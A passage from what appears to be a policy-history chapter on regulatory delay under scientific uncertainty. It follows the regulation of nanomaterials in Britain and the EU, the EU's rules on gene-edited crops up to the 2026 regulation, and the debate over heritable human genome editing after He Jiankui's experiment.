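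The academies concluded that many uses posed no new risk, but that no one could infer the toxicity of free nanoparticles from that of the same chemical in larger pieces. Studies of air pollution, mineral dusts and medicines suggested that some nanoparticles would be more toxic, weight for weight. Scientists did not know how long the particles last in the environment, whether they build up in living things, or how people come into contact with them, and lacked instruments to monitor the particles outside the laboratory. Carbon nanotubes worried the academies in particular, because they are long and thin like asbestos fibres.

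Instead of a moratorium, the academies recommended that factories and laboratories treat free nanoparticles as if they were hazardous, and that everyone avoid releasing them as far as possible. They called for a ban on using free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. They also wanted regulators to treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, which would have removed the problem of the shared registry number. To end the uncertainty, they proposed a research centre costing £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years.

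This deferral came with interim precautions and a means of ending it. The precautions cost little because most products could stay on sale, but ending the deferral depended on the government paying for the research.

### The government's promise and the money

Sainsbury (2005) presented the government's response to Parliament in March 2005. The government would review its safety rules, set up a group to coordinate research, consult industry and the EU on labels and on disclosing safety tests, and encourage public discussion. The Council for Science and Technology would check progress after two and five years. In this respect the British arrangement was better than that of the American assessment office, which had set neither a review date nor a reviewer for molecular machines in 1991.

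The government also accepted that companies should keep exposure and releases low, rejected a moratorium, and promised an "immediate programme of research". But it did not create the centre, and relied mainly on the research councils' ordinary grants, for which scientists propose their own topics and compete on originality. Testing whether a common particle is toxic is useful but seldom original, so such proposals tended to be turned down.

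By October 2006 the academies were complaining publicly that Britain had lost its early lead, in the Royal Society's submission to the two-year review, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2006). Regulators had concluded that they could not tell whether their rules were adequate until research filled the gaps in knowledge. Much existing law did not cover nanomaterials, and officials could not prohibit the release of free nanoparticles without evidence of harm. The government was funding too few of the studies that might supply this evidence, and relied on companies to hold back voluntarily.

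The Council's review of March 2007 put figures on the complaint:

| Purpose | Public money |
|---|---|
| Toxicology, health and environmental effects | about £3 million over five years |
| Measuring nanoparticles | about £10 million over five years |
| Promoting commercial use | £90 million over six years |
| Research grants in nanotechnology generally | £40 million a year |

Spending on toxicology, health and the environment therefore came to about £600,000 a year. This was roughly a tenth of what the academies had asked for, and about a hundredth of the combined annual spending on commercial promotion and general grants. Meanwhile an American inventory of nanotechnology consumer products grew from 212 items in March 2006 to 356 that November.

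The Council's judgment was not quite consistent. It found that the government was complying with its precautionary policy, and agreed that the evidence did not justify the moratorium that Greenpeace and the Soil Association had wanted. But it also said that only a substantial research effort could justify the policy, and that this effort had not yet happened. The academies welcomed the review and asked for earmarked money in the Royal Society's *Initial response to CST's review of Government's progress on nanotechnologies* (2007).

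Spending did rise. In a research report responding to the review, the UK Government said it expected to have funded around £10 million of safety research between 2005 and 2008. That is well below the academies' figure, and it may include work on measurement, which the Council had counted separately.

### The Royal Commission and the voluntary scheme

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing body that advised the government, reported in November 2008. It found that companies were developing and marketing nanomaterials at a pace "beyond the capacity of existing testing and regulatory arrangements" (quoted by the law blog InsureReinsure). *UK RCEP Releases Latest Report on Nanotechnology* (Bergeson, 2008) quotes the Commission on the "urgent need for more testing". The Commission doubted that existing rules could detect a problem before the materials were widespread, and Collingridge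 had the same worry about technologies in general.

It had also found no evidence that nanomaterials had harmed anyone. The UK Government (2009) opened its reply with this point. It agreed with most of the recommendations, in several cases by describing work already under way, and said it would prepare a national strategy. It accepted that the environment agencies should monitor nanomaterials where a specific risk appeared, but said that the necessary instruments did not exist yet, five years after the academies had asked for them.

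Firmer evidence on nanotubes came in 2008, when researchers at Edinburgh injected several kinds into the abdominal cavities of mice. Long nanotubes caused the same kind of inflammation as long asbestos fibres, and short ones did not. The government noted that this established one step on the way to mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, but did not prove that nanotubes cause the disease. It sought advice from Cambridge University, which thought current consumer uses were unlikely to pose a serious risk to the public. In 2009 the safety regulator told employers to keep nanotubes under a high level of control.

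Britain had also asked companies what nanomaterials they made, through a voluntary reporting scheme that began in 2006 and received 13 submissions in two years. Thirty-one organisations responded to a similar American scheme. The Council had said compulsory reporting should be the last resort if the voluntary scheme failed, while the academies had wanted the government to introduce it quickly. Hansen and colleagues report that France and California turned to compulsory reporting instead.

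### Three parliamentary reports, none on safety

Parliamentary technology assessment offices were studying nanotechnology in the same years. None of the three reports that Delvenne compares judged whether nanomaterials were safe.

| Office | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| France, May 2004 | Medicine | Nanobiotechnology will improve health, but knowledge is too narrow and needs more expertise |
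| Denmark, November 2004 | Citizens' attitudes | The hopes and fears of 29 people, mostly about ethics and risk |
| European Parliament, April 2007 | Replacing hazardous chemicals | Nanotechnology apparently cannot bring an exceptionally large increase in replacement |

This is partly because each office chose a question it could answer with its usual methods, consulting experts or asking citizens. Neither method produces toxicological data, and in 2004 there was little such data to summarise. The first studies showing lung damage from single-walled nanotubes in mice and rats came out that year.

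Lack of data is a weaker excuse for the 2007 report. The office had asked whether nanomaterials were good replacements for hazardous chemicals, and the answer depended partly on whether the nanomaterials were themselves hazardous. By then the EU had a scientific committee that assessed the risks of nanomaterials, and the office may reasonably have left safety to it.

The offices gave safety some attention. The Danish board convened experts for a separate study of nanotechnology and toxicology. The French office held a public hearing on risks and ethics in 2006, which concluded that the ethical issues were clear but the budgets were far too small. The Council for Science and Technology reached much the same view of British safety research a few months later.

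### The EU argues over a definition

In 2008 the European Commission reviewed its laws and concluded that they already covered nanomaterials in principle. This was true in a narrow sense, because nanosilver is a chemical and REACH applies to chemicals. The Commission also admitted that the test guidelines supporting REACH might not suit nanomaterials. Its one change to the law that year ended a registration exemption for carbon and graphite, which might also have covered nanotubes.

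In 2009 the European Parliament's environment committee adopted a report calling for "no data, no market", the principle that a company may not sell a substance until it has supplied safety data. REACH already contained this principle, but it meant little for nanomaterials if a company could supply data on the ordinary form. The full Parliament then rejected the Commission's conclusion that existing law was enough.

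Parliament got further with individual products. A cosmetics regulation of 2009 required companies to assess the safety of nanomaterials in their products and to print "nano" in brackets after the ingredient's name. These rules applied to insoluble or long-lasting materials that manufacturers had deliberately made at the nanoscale. Similar rules for novel foods failed when Parliament and the member states could not agree.

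Different laws were now likely to use different definitions, so in October 2011 the Commission recommended a common one. It defined a nanomaterial as any material, natural or manufactured, in which at least half of the particles measured between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. Regulators could lower that share to as little as 1 per cent where there was a particular concern.

The rule classifies a powder by the proportion of its particles that are small, regardless of their weight. A powder with equal numbers of 50-nanometre and 500-nanometre particles is a nanomaterial, even though the small ones make up only about a thousandth of its weight. If 49 per cent of the particles were small, the powder would not be a nanomaterial, although its effect on the lungs would hardly differ.

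Andrew Maynard, who co-wrote the chapter, argued that a single definition for every law might push the science aside and miss whatever makes a particle dangerous. Hermann Stamm of the Commission's research centre replied that a definition only had to identify a class of materials for attention, whether or not they turned out to be harmful. Stamm's answer seems right for a reporting duty, where a mistaken inclusion means some extra paperwork for a company. Maynard's objection is stronger where the definition triggers a restriction.

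The Commission had promised to review the definition by December 2014 but did not publish the revision until June 2022, seven and a half years late. The new version kept the 50% threshold and dropped the option of a lower one. The central rule therefore changed very little, which suggests that the Commission could have settled it much earlier.

Meanwhile, the Commission amended the annexes of REACH in December 2018. Since January 2020, companies have had to describe the nanoforms of a substance they register and supply safety information on them. The requirement took effect more than eleven years after the Commission had found existing law sufficient, and more than fifteen after the British academies had advised treating nanoparticles as new substances. The tonnage thresholds remain, so companies that make less than a tonne of a substance a year still need not register it.

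### Titanium dioxide

For decades, titanium dioxide was a permitted white colouring (E171) in sweets, chewing gum and sauces. In May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority announced that it could no longer consider the additive safe, because it could not rule out that E171 damages DNA. France had already suspended its use in food. The EU banned it from food in early 2022 and gave manufacturers six months to use it up. Great Britain, by then outside the EU, continued to allow it because its advisers were not persuaded by the European assessment.

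E171 came up for review because EU law requires periodic re-evaluation of old food additives. The nanomaterial rules had almost nothing to do with the ban. The food authority estimated that at most half the particles in E171 were nano-sized, so a typical batch could fall outside the 2011 definition of a nanomaterial.

The authority did not find that E171 had harmed anyone, either. But its unresolved doubts were enough for politicians to ban the additive, because companies may use a food additive only if it has been shown to be safe. In 2006, by contrast, British officials could not prohibit releases of free nanoparticles without evidence of harm. The same uncertainty can therefore lead to a ban or to continued use, depending on which law covers the particle.

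The evidence on titanium dioxide has also been hard to interpret. In a study published in 1995, rats that breathed nano-sized titanium dioxide for a long time developed malignant lung tumours more often than unexposed rats. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health relied on the study in 2011 when it called very fine titanium dioxide a potential cause of cancer at work. The EU later relied partly on the same study when it classified some titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens when inhaled. Manufacturers sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. It found that the EU's expert committee had misjudged how badly the dose overloaded the rats' lungs, because the committee had not allowed for the lower density of clumped particles. The EU's highest court upheld the annulment in August 2025.

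### What the delay cost

No one has shown that engineered nanomaterials have caused widespread illness. The evidence of danger comes mostly from studies of animals and cells. Besides the work on nanotubes and titanium dioxide, researchers have found slight liver damage in mice that swallowed nanosilver and inflamed lungs in rats that inhaled it. In one study, nanosilver strongly affected freshwater algae at about 4 micrograms per litre, though much of its effect may come from dissolved silver. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, based on animal studies.

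The lack of proven harm is only mildly reassuring, because Hansen and colleagues list studies of exposed people among the research still missing in 2012, and mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure. Workers are most at risk. A Washington Post reporter who visited an American nanomaterials company in 2006 saw masked men with pale dust on them emptying buckets of powder.

Regulators lost information that they could have collected cheaply. One estimate put world production of carbon nanotubes at about 900 tonnes in 2003. The consultancy's figure for 2006 was 65 tonnes, even though it also included fibres. Production is unlikely to have fallen that much during a boom, so at least one figure is probably badly wrong. The American inventory of consumer products reached 1,317 entries in 2011, but it recorded what sellers advertised and gave no quantities. Without compulsory reporting,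 no one could match later illnesses to earlier exposure.

The word "nano" also misled people when no one controlled its use. In March 2006 about 100 people in Germany needed hospital treatment for breathing problems after using a sealant spray called "Magic-Nano". Investigators found that it contained no nanoparticles. The injuries came from inhaling the aerosol, and the same product in a pump bottle had caused no reported injuries.

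Companies mainly lost certainty about their obligations. Makers of carbon nanotubes formed two groups to collect data for REACH. One treated nanotubes as new substances, which required new safety data. The other, which included Arkema and Bayer, treated them as ordinary graphite. A clear rule in 2008 would have put both groups under the same obligations. There seems to be no estimate of what the confusion cost, or of the sales companies lost because customers were wary.

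In 2005, companies could have limited releases and reported what they made without knowing how toxic each particle was. The British academies had already separated the urgent measures from those that could wait. An early rule would still have left some problems unsolved. Single-walled nanotubes alone may come in up to 50,000 variants, and the tests were unsuitable for many nanomaterials regardless of how the law defined them.

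### The Environment Agency's scorecard

In 2001 the European Environment Agency drew twelve lessons from fourteen cases, including asbestos, in which governments responded too slowly to warnings. Hansen and colleagues checked eleven reports on nanomaterials and four sets of EU rules against these lessons. They gave one mark for a passing mention of a lesson, two for substantial discussion and three for a strategy.

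No report or law received three marks on any lesson. All fifteen acknowledged ignorance and uncertainty, though the Commission's 2008 review was the only report to do so in passing. Nine addressed the lesson on avoiding "paralysis by analysis", eight of them in passing. None considered whether something other than a nanomaterial could meet the same need. The food additives law, under which the EU later banned titanium dioxide, received only one mark for its handling of uncertainty, so the scores were a poor guide to which rules would lead to action.

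The scores depend on the researchers' judgment, and for the reports they measure what experts wrote, which governments could ignore. The chapter concluded more broadly that officials had responded better to nanomaterials than to earlier technologies, but slowly and sometimes complacently. It cites a 1977 study of 45 public alarms about technology, in which institutions typically took one or two decades to deal with a problem. For nanomaterials, the REACH duties of 2020 came about fifteen and a half years after the academies' report and thirty years after the rat studies of 1990.

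## Gene-edited crops in the European Union, 2007 to 2026

The EU's rules on GM crops had a gap similar to the one in its chemicals law. Legislators adopted the current directive on GM organisms in 2001, during the halt on new approvals, when genetic modification usually meant inserting foreign genes. Researchers then learned to change a few letters of a plant's DNA without leaving foreign DNA behind. In 2007 the European Commission began to consider whether the directive covered such plants, and it still had not decided when a court ruled on the question in 2018. In June 2026 the EU adopted a new law that exempts many of these plants.

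### The 2001 definition

The directive defines a GM organism as one whose genetic material has been changed in a way that "does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". It exempts some of these organisms, including those produced by mutagenesis, which means causing mutations. For decades breeders have treated seeds with radiation or chemicals and picked useful plants from the random results. According to *Divergence and convergence in international regulatory policies regarding genome-edited food*, legislators exempted these methods because they had a "long safety record".

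Gene editing also causes mutations, but at a place the researcher chooses. In CRISPR editing, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012, an enzyme cuts the DNA at that place, and the cell often makes a small error when it repairs the cut. The edited plant can have the same DNA as a plant that mutated by chance.

An edited plant is a GM organism if classification depends on the method of alteration, though the exemption for mutagenesis might still cover it. If only the result matters, an edited plant that could have arisen in nature is not a GM organism. The classification mattered because a GM crop needs a risk assessment, EU approval, tracing through the supply chain and a label, while an ordinary new variety needs none of these.

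### The postponed interpretation

In October 2007 the Commission set up a working group to decide which new techniques came under the directive. The group worked until 2011 without agreeing on all of them, and the Commission never formally adopted the group's report. The Commission also asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) about the risks of three techniques. In 2012 EFSA found that cisgenic plants, which receive a gene from their own species or one they can cross with, were comparable to conventionally bred plants. That finding ended the expert deferral on cisgenic plants, but the political decision was deferred for another fourteen years.

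The Commission first considered a new law, then chose to write legal guidance on the existing one, citing "the absence of consensus amongst the main political EU actors" and public hostility to GM organisms. This account comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Biotech lobby’s push for new GMOs to escape regulation*, which relies on internal documents the Commission had to release. The organisation, which campaigns against corporate lobbying and opposes the new techniques, points out that the European Parliament has no formal role in guidance, and that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has the last word if governments disagree with the guidance.

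The Commission repeatedly postponed the guidance, each time saying that the analysis was complex. Meanwhile, companies wanted to start field trials. Between 2012 and 2014 the German company BASF and the American company Cibus asked authorities in Britain, Sweden, Finland and elsewhere about a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape made by an early editing method, which they hoped to plant without the risk assessment that GM crops require. Finland complained that its officials were "in a legally challenging position" because they had to answer the companies without knowing the rules. It asked the Commission to respond by April 2014, but the Commission told it to be patient.

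In 2015 the Commission asked governments to wait for its interpretation. Some national authorities, including those in Germany and Sweden, decided individual cases themselves and told developers that particular edited plants were not GM organisms. The Commission planned to publish a draft decision in February 2016 but had issued no guidance when the court ruled.

Expert groups on synthetic biology followed the working group and EFSA, and the Commission's chief scientific advisers issued notes in 2016 and 2017. None of this led the Commission to decide whether the plants were GM organisms. In *Restore politics in societal debates on new genomic techniques*, Poort, Swart and colleagues (2022) argue that this pattern was no accident, because officials often use consultations to put off political choices. They add that more facts cannot settle a dispute about what kind of farming Europe should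 have. The working group's failure supports them to some extent, because its members had to interpret a legal definition, which further safety studies could not clarify.

### The French case

The decision came from a lawsuit by the farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight other French groups. In July 2013 they asked the agriculture minister to oppose herbicide-tolerant crops. According to *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts*, they wrote to the prime minister in December 2014 to request a ban on herbicide-tolerant varieties of oilseed rape, and went to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, in March 2015. The Council of State referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice.

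In January 2018, before the court ruled, Advocate General Michal Bobek advised it that the exemption for mutagenesis covered new methods as well as old ones, provided they did not use recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists join together outside the organism). He did not think a method needed a long safety record to qualify.

On 25 July 2018 the court disagreed. It reasoned that mutagenesis alters genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally, so its products are GM organisms. It interpreted the exemption in light of the legislators' reason for it, which was the exempted methods' long safety record. Methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 had no such record. The court thought their risks might be similar to those of inserting foreign genes, so exempting them would defeat the directive's purpose of preventing harm.

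According to the legal analysis *The Judgment of the CJEU of 25 July 2018 on Mutagenesis*, the decisive point was a lack of "certainty" that edited plants were safe. The judges did not find that the plants were dangerous. Even if that certainty came later, the EU's legislators would still have to act before the plants could be exempt from the rules. The ruling therefore settled the legal question but left the political choice to the Parliament and the member states.

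Laboratories can usually detect an inserted foreign gene, but no test can show whether a small mutation came from editing or from chance, so under the ruling an authority might have to enforce the GM rules on a plant that it could not tell apart from an exempt one. GMWatch's *Commission drags its feet over detection methods for new GMOs* (2018) alleges that in 2017 the Commission refused to let the EU's network of GM laboratories work on detection. Meunier's *New GMOs* (2018) reported that the Commission left enforcement to the member states after the ruling.

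### From the ruling to the new law

In November 2018 the Commission's chief scientific advisers called the 2001 directive "no longer fit for purpose". Research Professional News' *Environmentalists oppose changes to GMO laws* (2018) reported that green groups wanted the EU to enforce the directive first. A year later the member states' ministers asked the Commission for a study, which it published on 29 April 2021.

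Like the court, the study counted every organism made with techniques that had emerged since 2001 as a GM organism. It found that approval and risk assessment could be disproportionate for some edited plants, and that authorities would struggle to enforce the rules. But its conclusions were tentative. Poort and colleagues quote it as finding "strong indications" that the law did not suit some of the techniques, and as stating that follow-up work "should confirm whether adaptation is needed". The preamble to the 2026 law cites the same study as having concluded that the old law was not fit for purpose, so the certainty seems to have grown between 2021 and 2026.

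Poort and colleagues criticised the study's consultation questionnaire, in which they counted two questions about ethics and 25 about the use of the techniques and experience with them. Corporate Europe Observatory (2021) complained that the Commission had played down what the new crops were for. Of 16 plants that the Commission's research centre had classed as close to market, six were herbicide-tolerant and only two resisted pests or diseases.

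The Commission proposed a new law on 5 July 2023. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) had already briefed members of the Parliament on the study, reporting that existing legislation had limited capacity to keep pace with science. But when the French food safety agency, ANSES, questioned the scientific basis of the proposal's criteria for exempting plants, the Parliament turned to EFSA. In its *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I*, published in July 2024, EFSA's panel answered that plants with the same types and numbers of changes already exist through natural mutation or random mutagenesis. It concluded that the exempted plants were equivalent to conventional ones in their likely risks.

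The preamble to the final law cites EFSA, the Commission's scientific advisers and the network of GM laboratories. It mentions no parliamentary technology assessment office, though such offices may have influenced individual members.

The Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025, and the Parliament approved it without amendment on 17 June 2026. The Cypriot and Hungarian parliaments had objected that the EU should leave the matter to its members, according to the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). Austria voted against the law. Verfassungsblog's commentary *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the law the most radical change to the EU's GM rules in three decades.

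### The rules of 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) applies to gene-edited and cisgenic plants with no genetic material from species they could not cross with. It divides them into two categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Changes that nature or conventional breeding could also produce | All others |
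| Before sale | Check against the criteria, without a risk assessment | Risk assessment and approval, with lighter data requirements in some cases |
| Label | Seed and other planting material only | Seed and food |
| National bans on growing | No | Yes |
| Organic farming | Not allowed | Not allowed |

A gene-edited plant qualifies for category 1 if each edit replaces or inserts at most 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) or deletes any number of them. Developers may make no more than three of these edits in any protein-coding sequence. A cisgenic plant may receive much longer pieces of DNA if they already exist as continuous sequences in relatives it can breed with and do not interrupt one of the plant's own genes in a new way.

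The total may not exceed 20 changes for each copy of the plant's basic set of chromosomes. Ordinary maize, which has two copies, could therefore carry up to 40 changes, and bread wheat, which has six, up to 120.

Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide fall into category 2 however small the edit. The legislators reasoned that careless use of herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". Britain's earlier farm-scale trials supported this reasoning. The rule also addresses part of Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint, since the six herbicide-tolerant plants in the 2021 survey would have to go through approval.

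The descendants of a category 1 plant keep its status if breeders use only conventional crossing. The EU will list the plants in a public database. The food will carry no label. If an edit significantly changes a food's nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances, the separate law on novel foods will require a risk assessment.

Anyone seeking category 1 status for a plant must disclose the patents they know of on it, but licensing on fair terms is voluntary. In a joint letter that April, *New Genomic Techniques* (2026), critics warned that patents would expose farmers and small seed breeders to infringement claims. The legislators largely deferred this problem. They ordered a voluntary code of conduct and an expert group, and told the Commission to assess the effects of patents one year after the first products reach the market. If the Commission finds serious barriers, it must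 propose binding rules where appropriate.

The legislators also put off deciding whether category 1 plants are compatible with organic farming, and banned them there until "further consideration takes place". They left animals, fungi and microorganisms out of the reform because scientists know less about them. In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) generally welcome the reform but count these among its remaining limits. The wait may be short for microorganisms, since the Commission proposed easier rules for some of them in 2025. Unlike the Commission's promised guidance, the deferral on patents at least specifies an event that reopens the question and a body that must return to it.

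The EU published the regulation on 26 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026), it entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old GM rules. The Commission needs the two years to specify how developers must prove that a plant meets the criteria, and plans to adopt those details in early 2028.

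### The court challenges

Slovakia announced on 2 September 2026 that it would sue. According to SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports the case, the government argues that the 2018 ruling made all such plants GM organisms, so the same rules must apply to them. This argument is weak on its own, because the court was interpreting the 2001 directive, which legislators can change. Slovakia needs to show that the regulation conflicts with higher law, such as the precautionary principle in the EU treaties. Bio Austria (2026), an association of organic farmers, says the regulation violates that principle.

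Farm businesses and associations filed a separate suit on 21 September, arguing that dropping the testing and labelling duties breaches higher EU law, as taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* (2026) reported. The court's website listed both cases two days later, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. As a member state, Slovakia can challenge any EU law, but the private claimants must first show that the regulation affects them directly and individually, which is difficult with a general law. Neither suit suspends the regulation unless the judges order it.

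England moved faster than the EU, but its early decision did not give breeders settled rules either. According to GMWatch's *Review 606*, the High Court ruled in June 2026 that the British government had acted irrationally and unlawfully when it dropped mandatory labelling and tracing of gene-edited organisms. If the ruling stands, the government may have to restore some of those requirements.

### What the delay cost

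Supporters of the reform say the old rules drove away investment. In 2018 the Commission's scientific advisers warned that the directive could reduce incentives to invest, hold back research and keep crops off the market, but this was only a forecast. The patent record suggests a more mixed effect. In 2012, after about five years of legal uncertainty, industry lobbyists told Commission officials that the EU ranked second in the world for patent applications on the new techniques. By the industry's own account, the uncertainty had not stopped Europeans from inventing. But companies can patent a plant in Europe and grow it elsewhere, and the uncertainty mattered most when they needed permission for a field trial.

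Europeans probably missed few products until recently. Most of the plants in the 2021 survey were still in research and development, and Corporate Europe Observatory compared them to "vapourware", software that companies announce but may never sell. The loss is probably growing, though. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* reports that gene-edited crops, including drought-tolerant maize and low-gluten wheat, are already entering markets in major exporting countries. European growers cannot use the easier route until at least July 2028.

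It is hard to say how much sooner the EU could have decided. The new law came just under eight years after the ruling. At that pace, if the Commission had asked for legislation in 2012 instead of promising guidance, the EU would have had a law in about 2020. But CRISPR was new in 2012, and EFSA published several of the opinions behind the new criteria between 2020 and 2024, so a law written in 2012 would have had to rely on much less evidence.

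Early guidance exempting edited plants might have been worse than no guidance. The court would probably have rejected it in 2018, after farmers had begun to plant the crops. It could also have let through the herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape that companies were promoting at the time, which the 2026 law keeps under GM rules. Alternatively, the Commission could have applied the GM rules to all edited plants from the start and asked for a new law at the same time. Officials in Finland and elsewhere would then have known what to tell companies, and legislators could have used those years to write the criteria.

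Critics worry instead about the risk checks that the new law drops. An official who verifies category 1 status compares the edits with the criteria and does not assess the plant's effects. Supporters reply that conventional breeding also produces unexpected changes, and that it makes no sense to test an edited plant more strictly than an identical one that arose by chance. This is persuasive for a single small edit but less so for a plant with dozens of simultaneous edits, because chance could produce each change but would hardly ever produce that combination. EFSA answered that conventional plants with similar types and numbers of changes exist. Their existence does not mean that any particular combination has a history of safe use. The disagreement resembles the old dispute over whether combined risks simply add up or amplify each other.

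The law requires the Commission to monitor the plants' effects on health and the environment. Its first report is due three to seven years after the first decision on a plant, and a full evaluation follows two to three years after that. If the first decision comes in late 2028, the evaluation will appear between 2033 and 2038. The seed labels will help ecologists find the fields where these plants grow. But nobody will record who eats the unlabelled food, so researchers would find it very difficult to link a later health problem to a particular plant.

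## Heritable human genome editing, 2015 to 2026

CRISPR, the technique that unsettled the EU's rules on plants, also works in human embryos. In December 2015 an international committee of scientists, lawyers and ethicists declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, egg or sperm cell, and set two conditions for reconsidering. By late 2026 no one had met either condition, but one scientist had produced edited babies and several companies had formed to develop the technology.

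### What an embryo edit changes

Most gene editing in medicine changes somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction. When American doctors gave a baby boy with a metabolic disorder a custom-made CRISPR treatment, they edited his liver cells, so any mistake would probably have affected only him.

Every cell in the body descends from a single fertilised egg, including the cells that later make eggs or sperm, so an edit to the fertilised egg can pass to the child's own children. If the edit is on one of the two copies of a gene, each of those children has a 50% chance of inheriting it. An edit made to an egg or sperm cell before fertilisation can be inherited in the same way.

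The editing enzyme may cut the DNA in the wrong place (an off-target edit). Even after a correct cut, the cell may repair the damage badly and lose a long stretch of DNA, or occasionally a whole chromosome. *Article Watch, August 2026* (2026), a digest of recent research, gives these errors as the reason standard CRISPR is unsuitable for embryos. The enzyme may also edit only some of an embryo's cells, producing a "mosaic" embryo.

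Mosaicism makes a reliable check before pregnancy almost impossible, because clinics can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If a fifth of an embryo's cells carry a bad edit and the clinic tests five, the chance that all five look healthy is 0.8⁵, or about one in three, even if the five are a random sample.

Few couples need heritable genome editing, because most people who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by having their IVF embryos screened. If both parents have one faulty copy of a gene that causes disease only when both copies are faulty, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of the disease, and the chance that all of four embryos have it is one in 256. Screening cannot help if both parents have two faulty copies, since every embryo will then have the disease. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), a 2019 analysis of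 19 single-gene disorders estimated that couples certain to pass one on have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. There may be up to 200 such couples in India with the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa with sickle cell disease.

### The two tests of 2015

The 2015 committee had organised a summit in Washington for the American, British and Chinese science academies. Its closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), set out the two tests. Researchers had to resolve questions of safety and effectiveness, weighing the risks against the benefits and alternatives, and there had to be "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The committee encouraged laboratory research and wanted the question "revisited on a regular basis". It was concerned, among other things, that edits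 would be difficult to remove once in the population and would not stay in one country.

The committee did not explain how to recognise a consensus or who had to be part of it. It accepted that each nation makes its own laws, but also described the human genome as shared among all nations.

Fifteen days later the US Congress passed a budget law that barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from reviewing research on embryos with heritable modifications, which effectively made pregnancies with such embryos illegal in the United States. Unlike the experts' deferral, which had conditions but no end date, the clause sets no conditions and expires with the budget, so Congress has had to renew it every year.

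In February 2017 a committee of the US academies relaxed the second test, requiring public input but not public agreement. The committee concluded in the National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) that clinical trials might be permissible under ten criteria, including a serious disease, no reasonable alternatives, strict oversight and follow-up over several generations. It still thought the technique was not ready to try in humans, but added that "caution does not mean prohibition", according to the National Academies' *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017).

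The committee admitted that terms such as "reasonable alternatives" were "necessarily vague", and that opponents might find the criteria strict enough to prevent every trial. Critics thought its conclusion could lead to trials. *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report* calls the conclusion a "striking departure" from the laws of dozens of countries and from the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty.

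Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics went further in July 2018. It proposed that editing should be consistent with the welfare of the future person and should not increase disadvantage, discrimination or division in society. These principles concern the effects of editing, so a use of editing could satisfy them even if many people objected. The council still wanted a broad public debate before any change in British law. It also compared embryo editing to infertility treatment, because an embryo in a dish is "not an actual person but a possible person".

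### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited with CRISPR. The edit targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. People who naturally lack a working copy resist the virus. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the edit met no medical need.

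The editing also failed to give either girl the natural protective version of the gene. He Jiankui's data suggested that one twin still had a normal copy, which would leave her open to infection, and that the embryos were mosaic. No one knows what the new versions of the gene do over a lifetime. A court later revealed the birth of a third edited child, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. He Jiankui served three years in prison and was fined three million yuan, then about $430,000.

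The summit's organisers called the procedure irresponsible in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). They criticised its weak medical reason, poor study design, failure to protect the research subjects and secrecy. In the same statement they wrote that it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials.

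The 2015 wording required broad agreement in society, so He Jiankui could not have claimed that it permitted his experiment. In 2017 the American committee dropped that requirement, the only one a scientist could not claim to have met alone. The new criteria left more room for self-deception, because HIV is a serious disease and the natural protective variant is common in some healthy populations. He Jiankui reportedly believed that his experiment met the criteria, although it plainly failed those on alternatives, oversight and transparency.

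This supports the view that soft conditions encouraged the attempt. It can also be argued that the norm held, since scientists around the world condemned the experiment, China imprisoned He Jiankui, and no one has announced another such birth. But the condemnation came only after the births, and several American scientists had known of the plan without raising a public alarm. He Jiankui's secrecy also suggests that he expected other scientists to object. The 2017 wording probably gave him a justification more than a motive, and a stricter text might not have stopped him, since he was hiding the work.

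### A moratorium or a pathway

The experts then disagreed about what to do. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a moratorium of perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and judged that its own society broadly agreed. The signatories included the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier and Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker, who had served on the German inquiry commission of the 1980s and on the summit committee of 2015.

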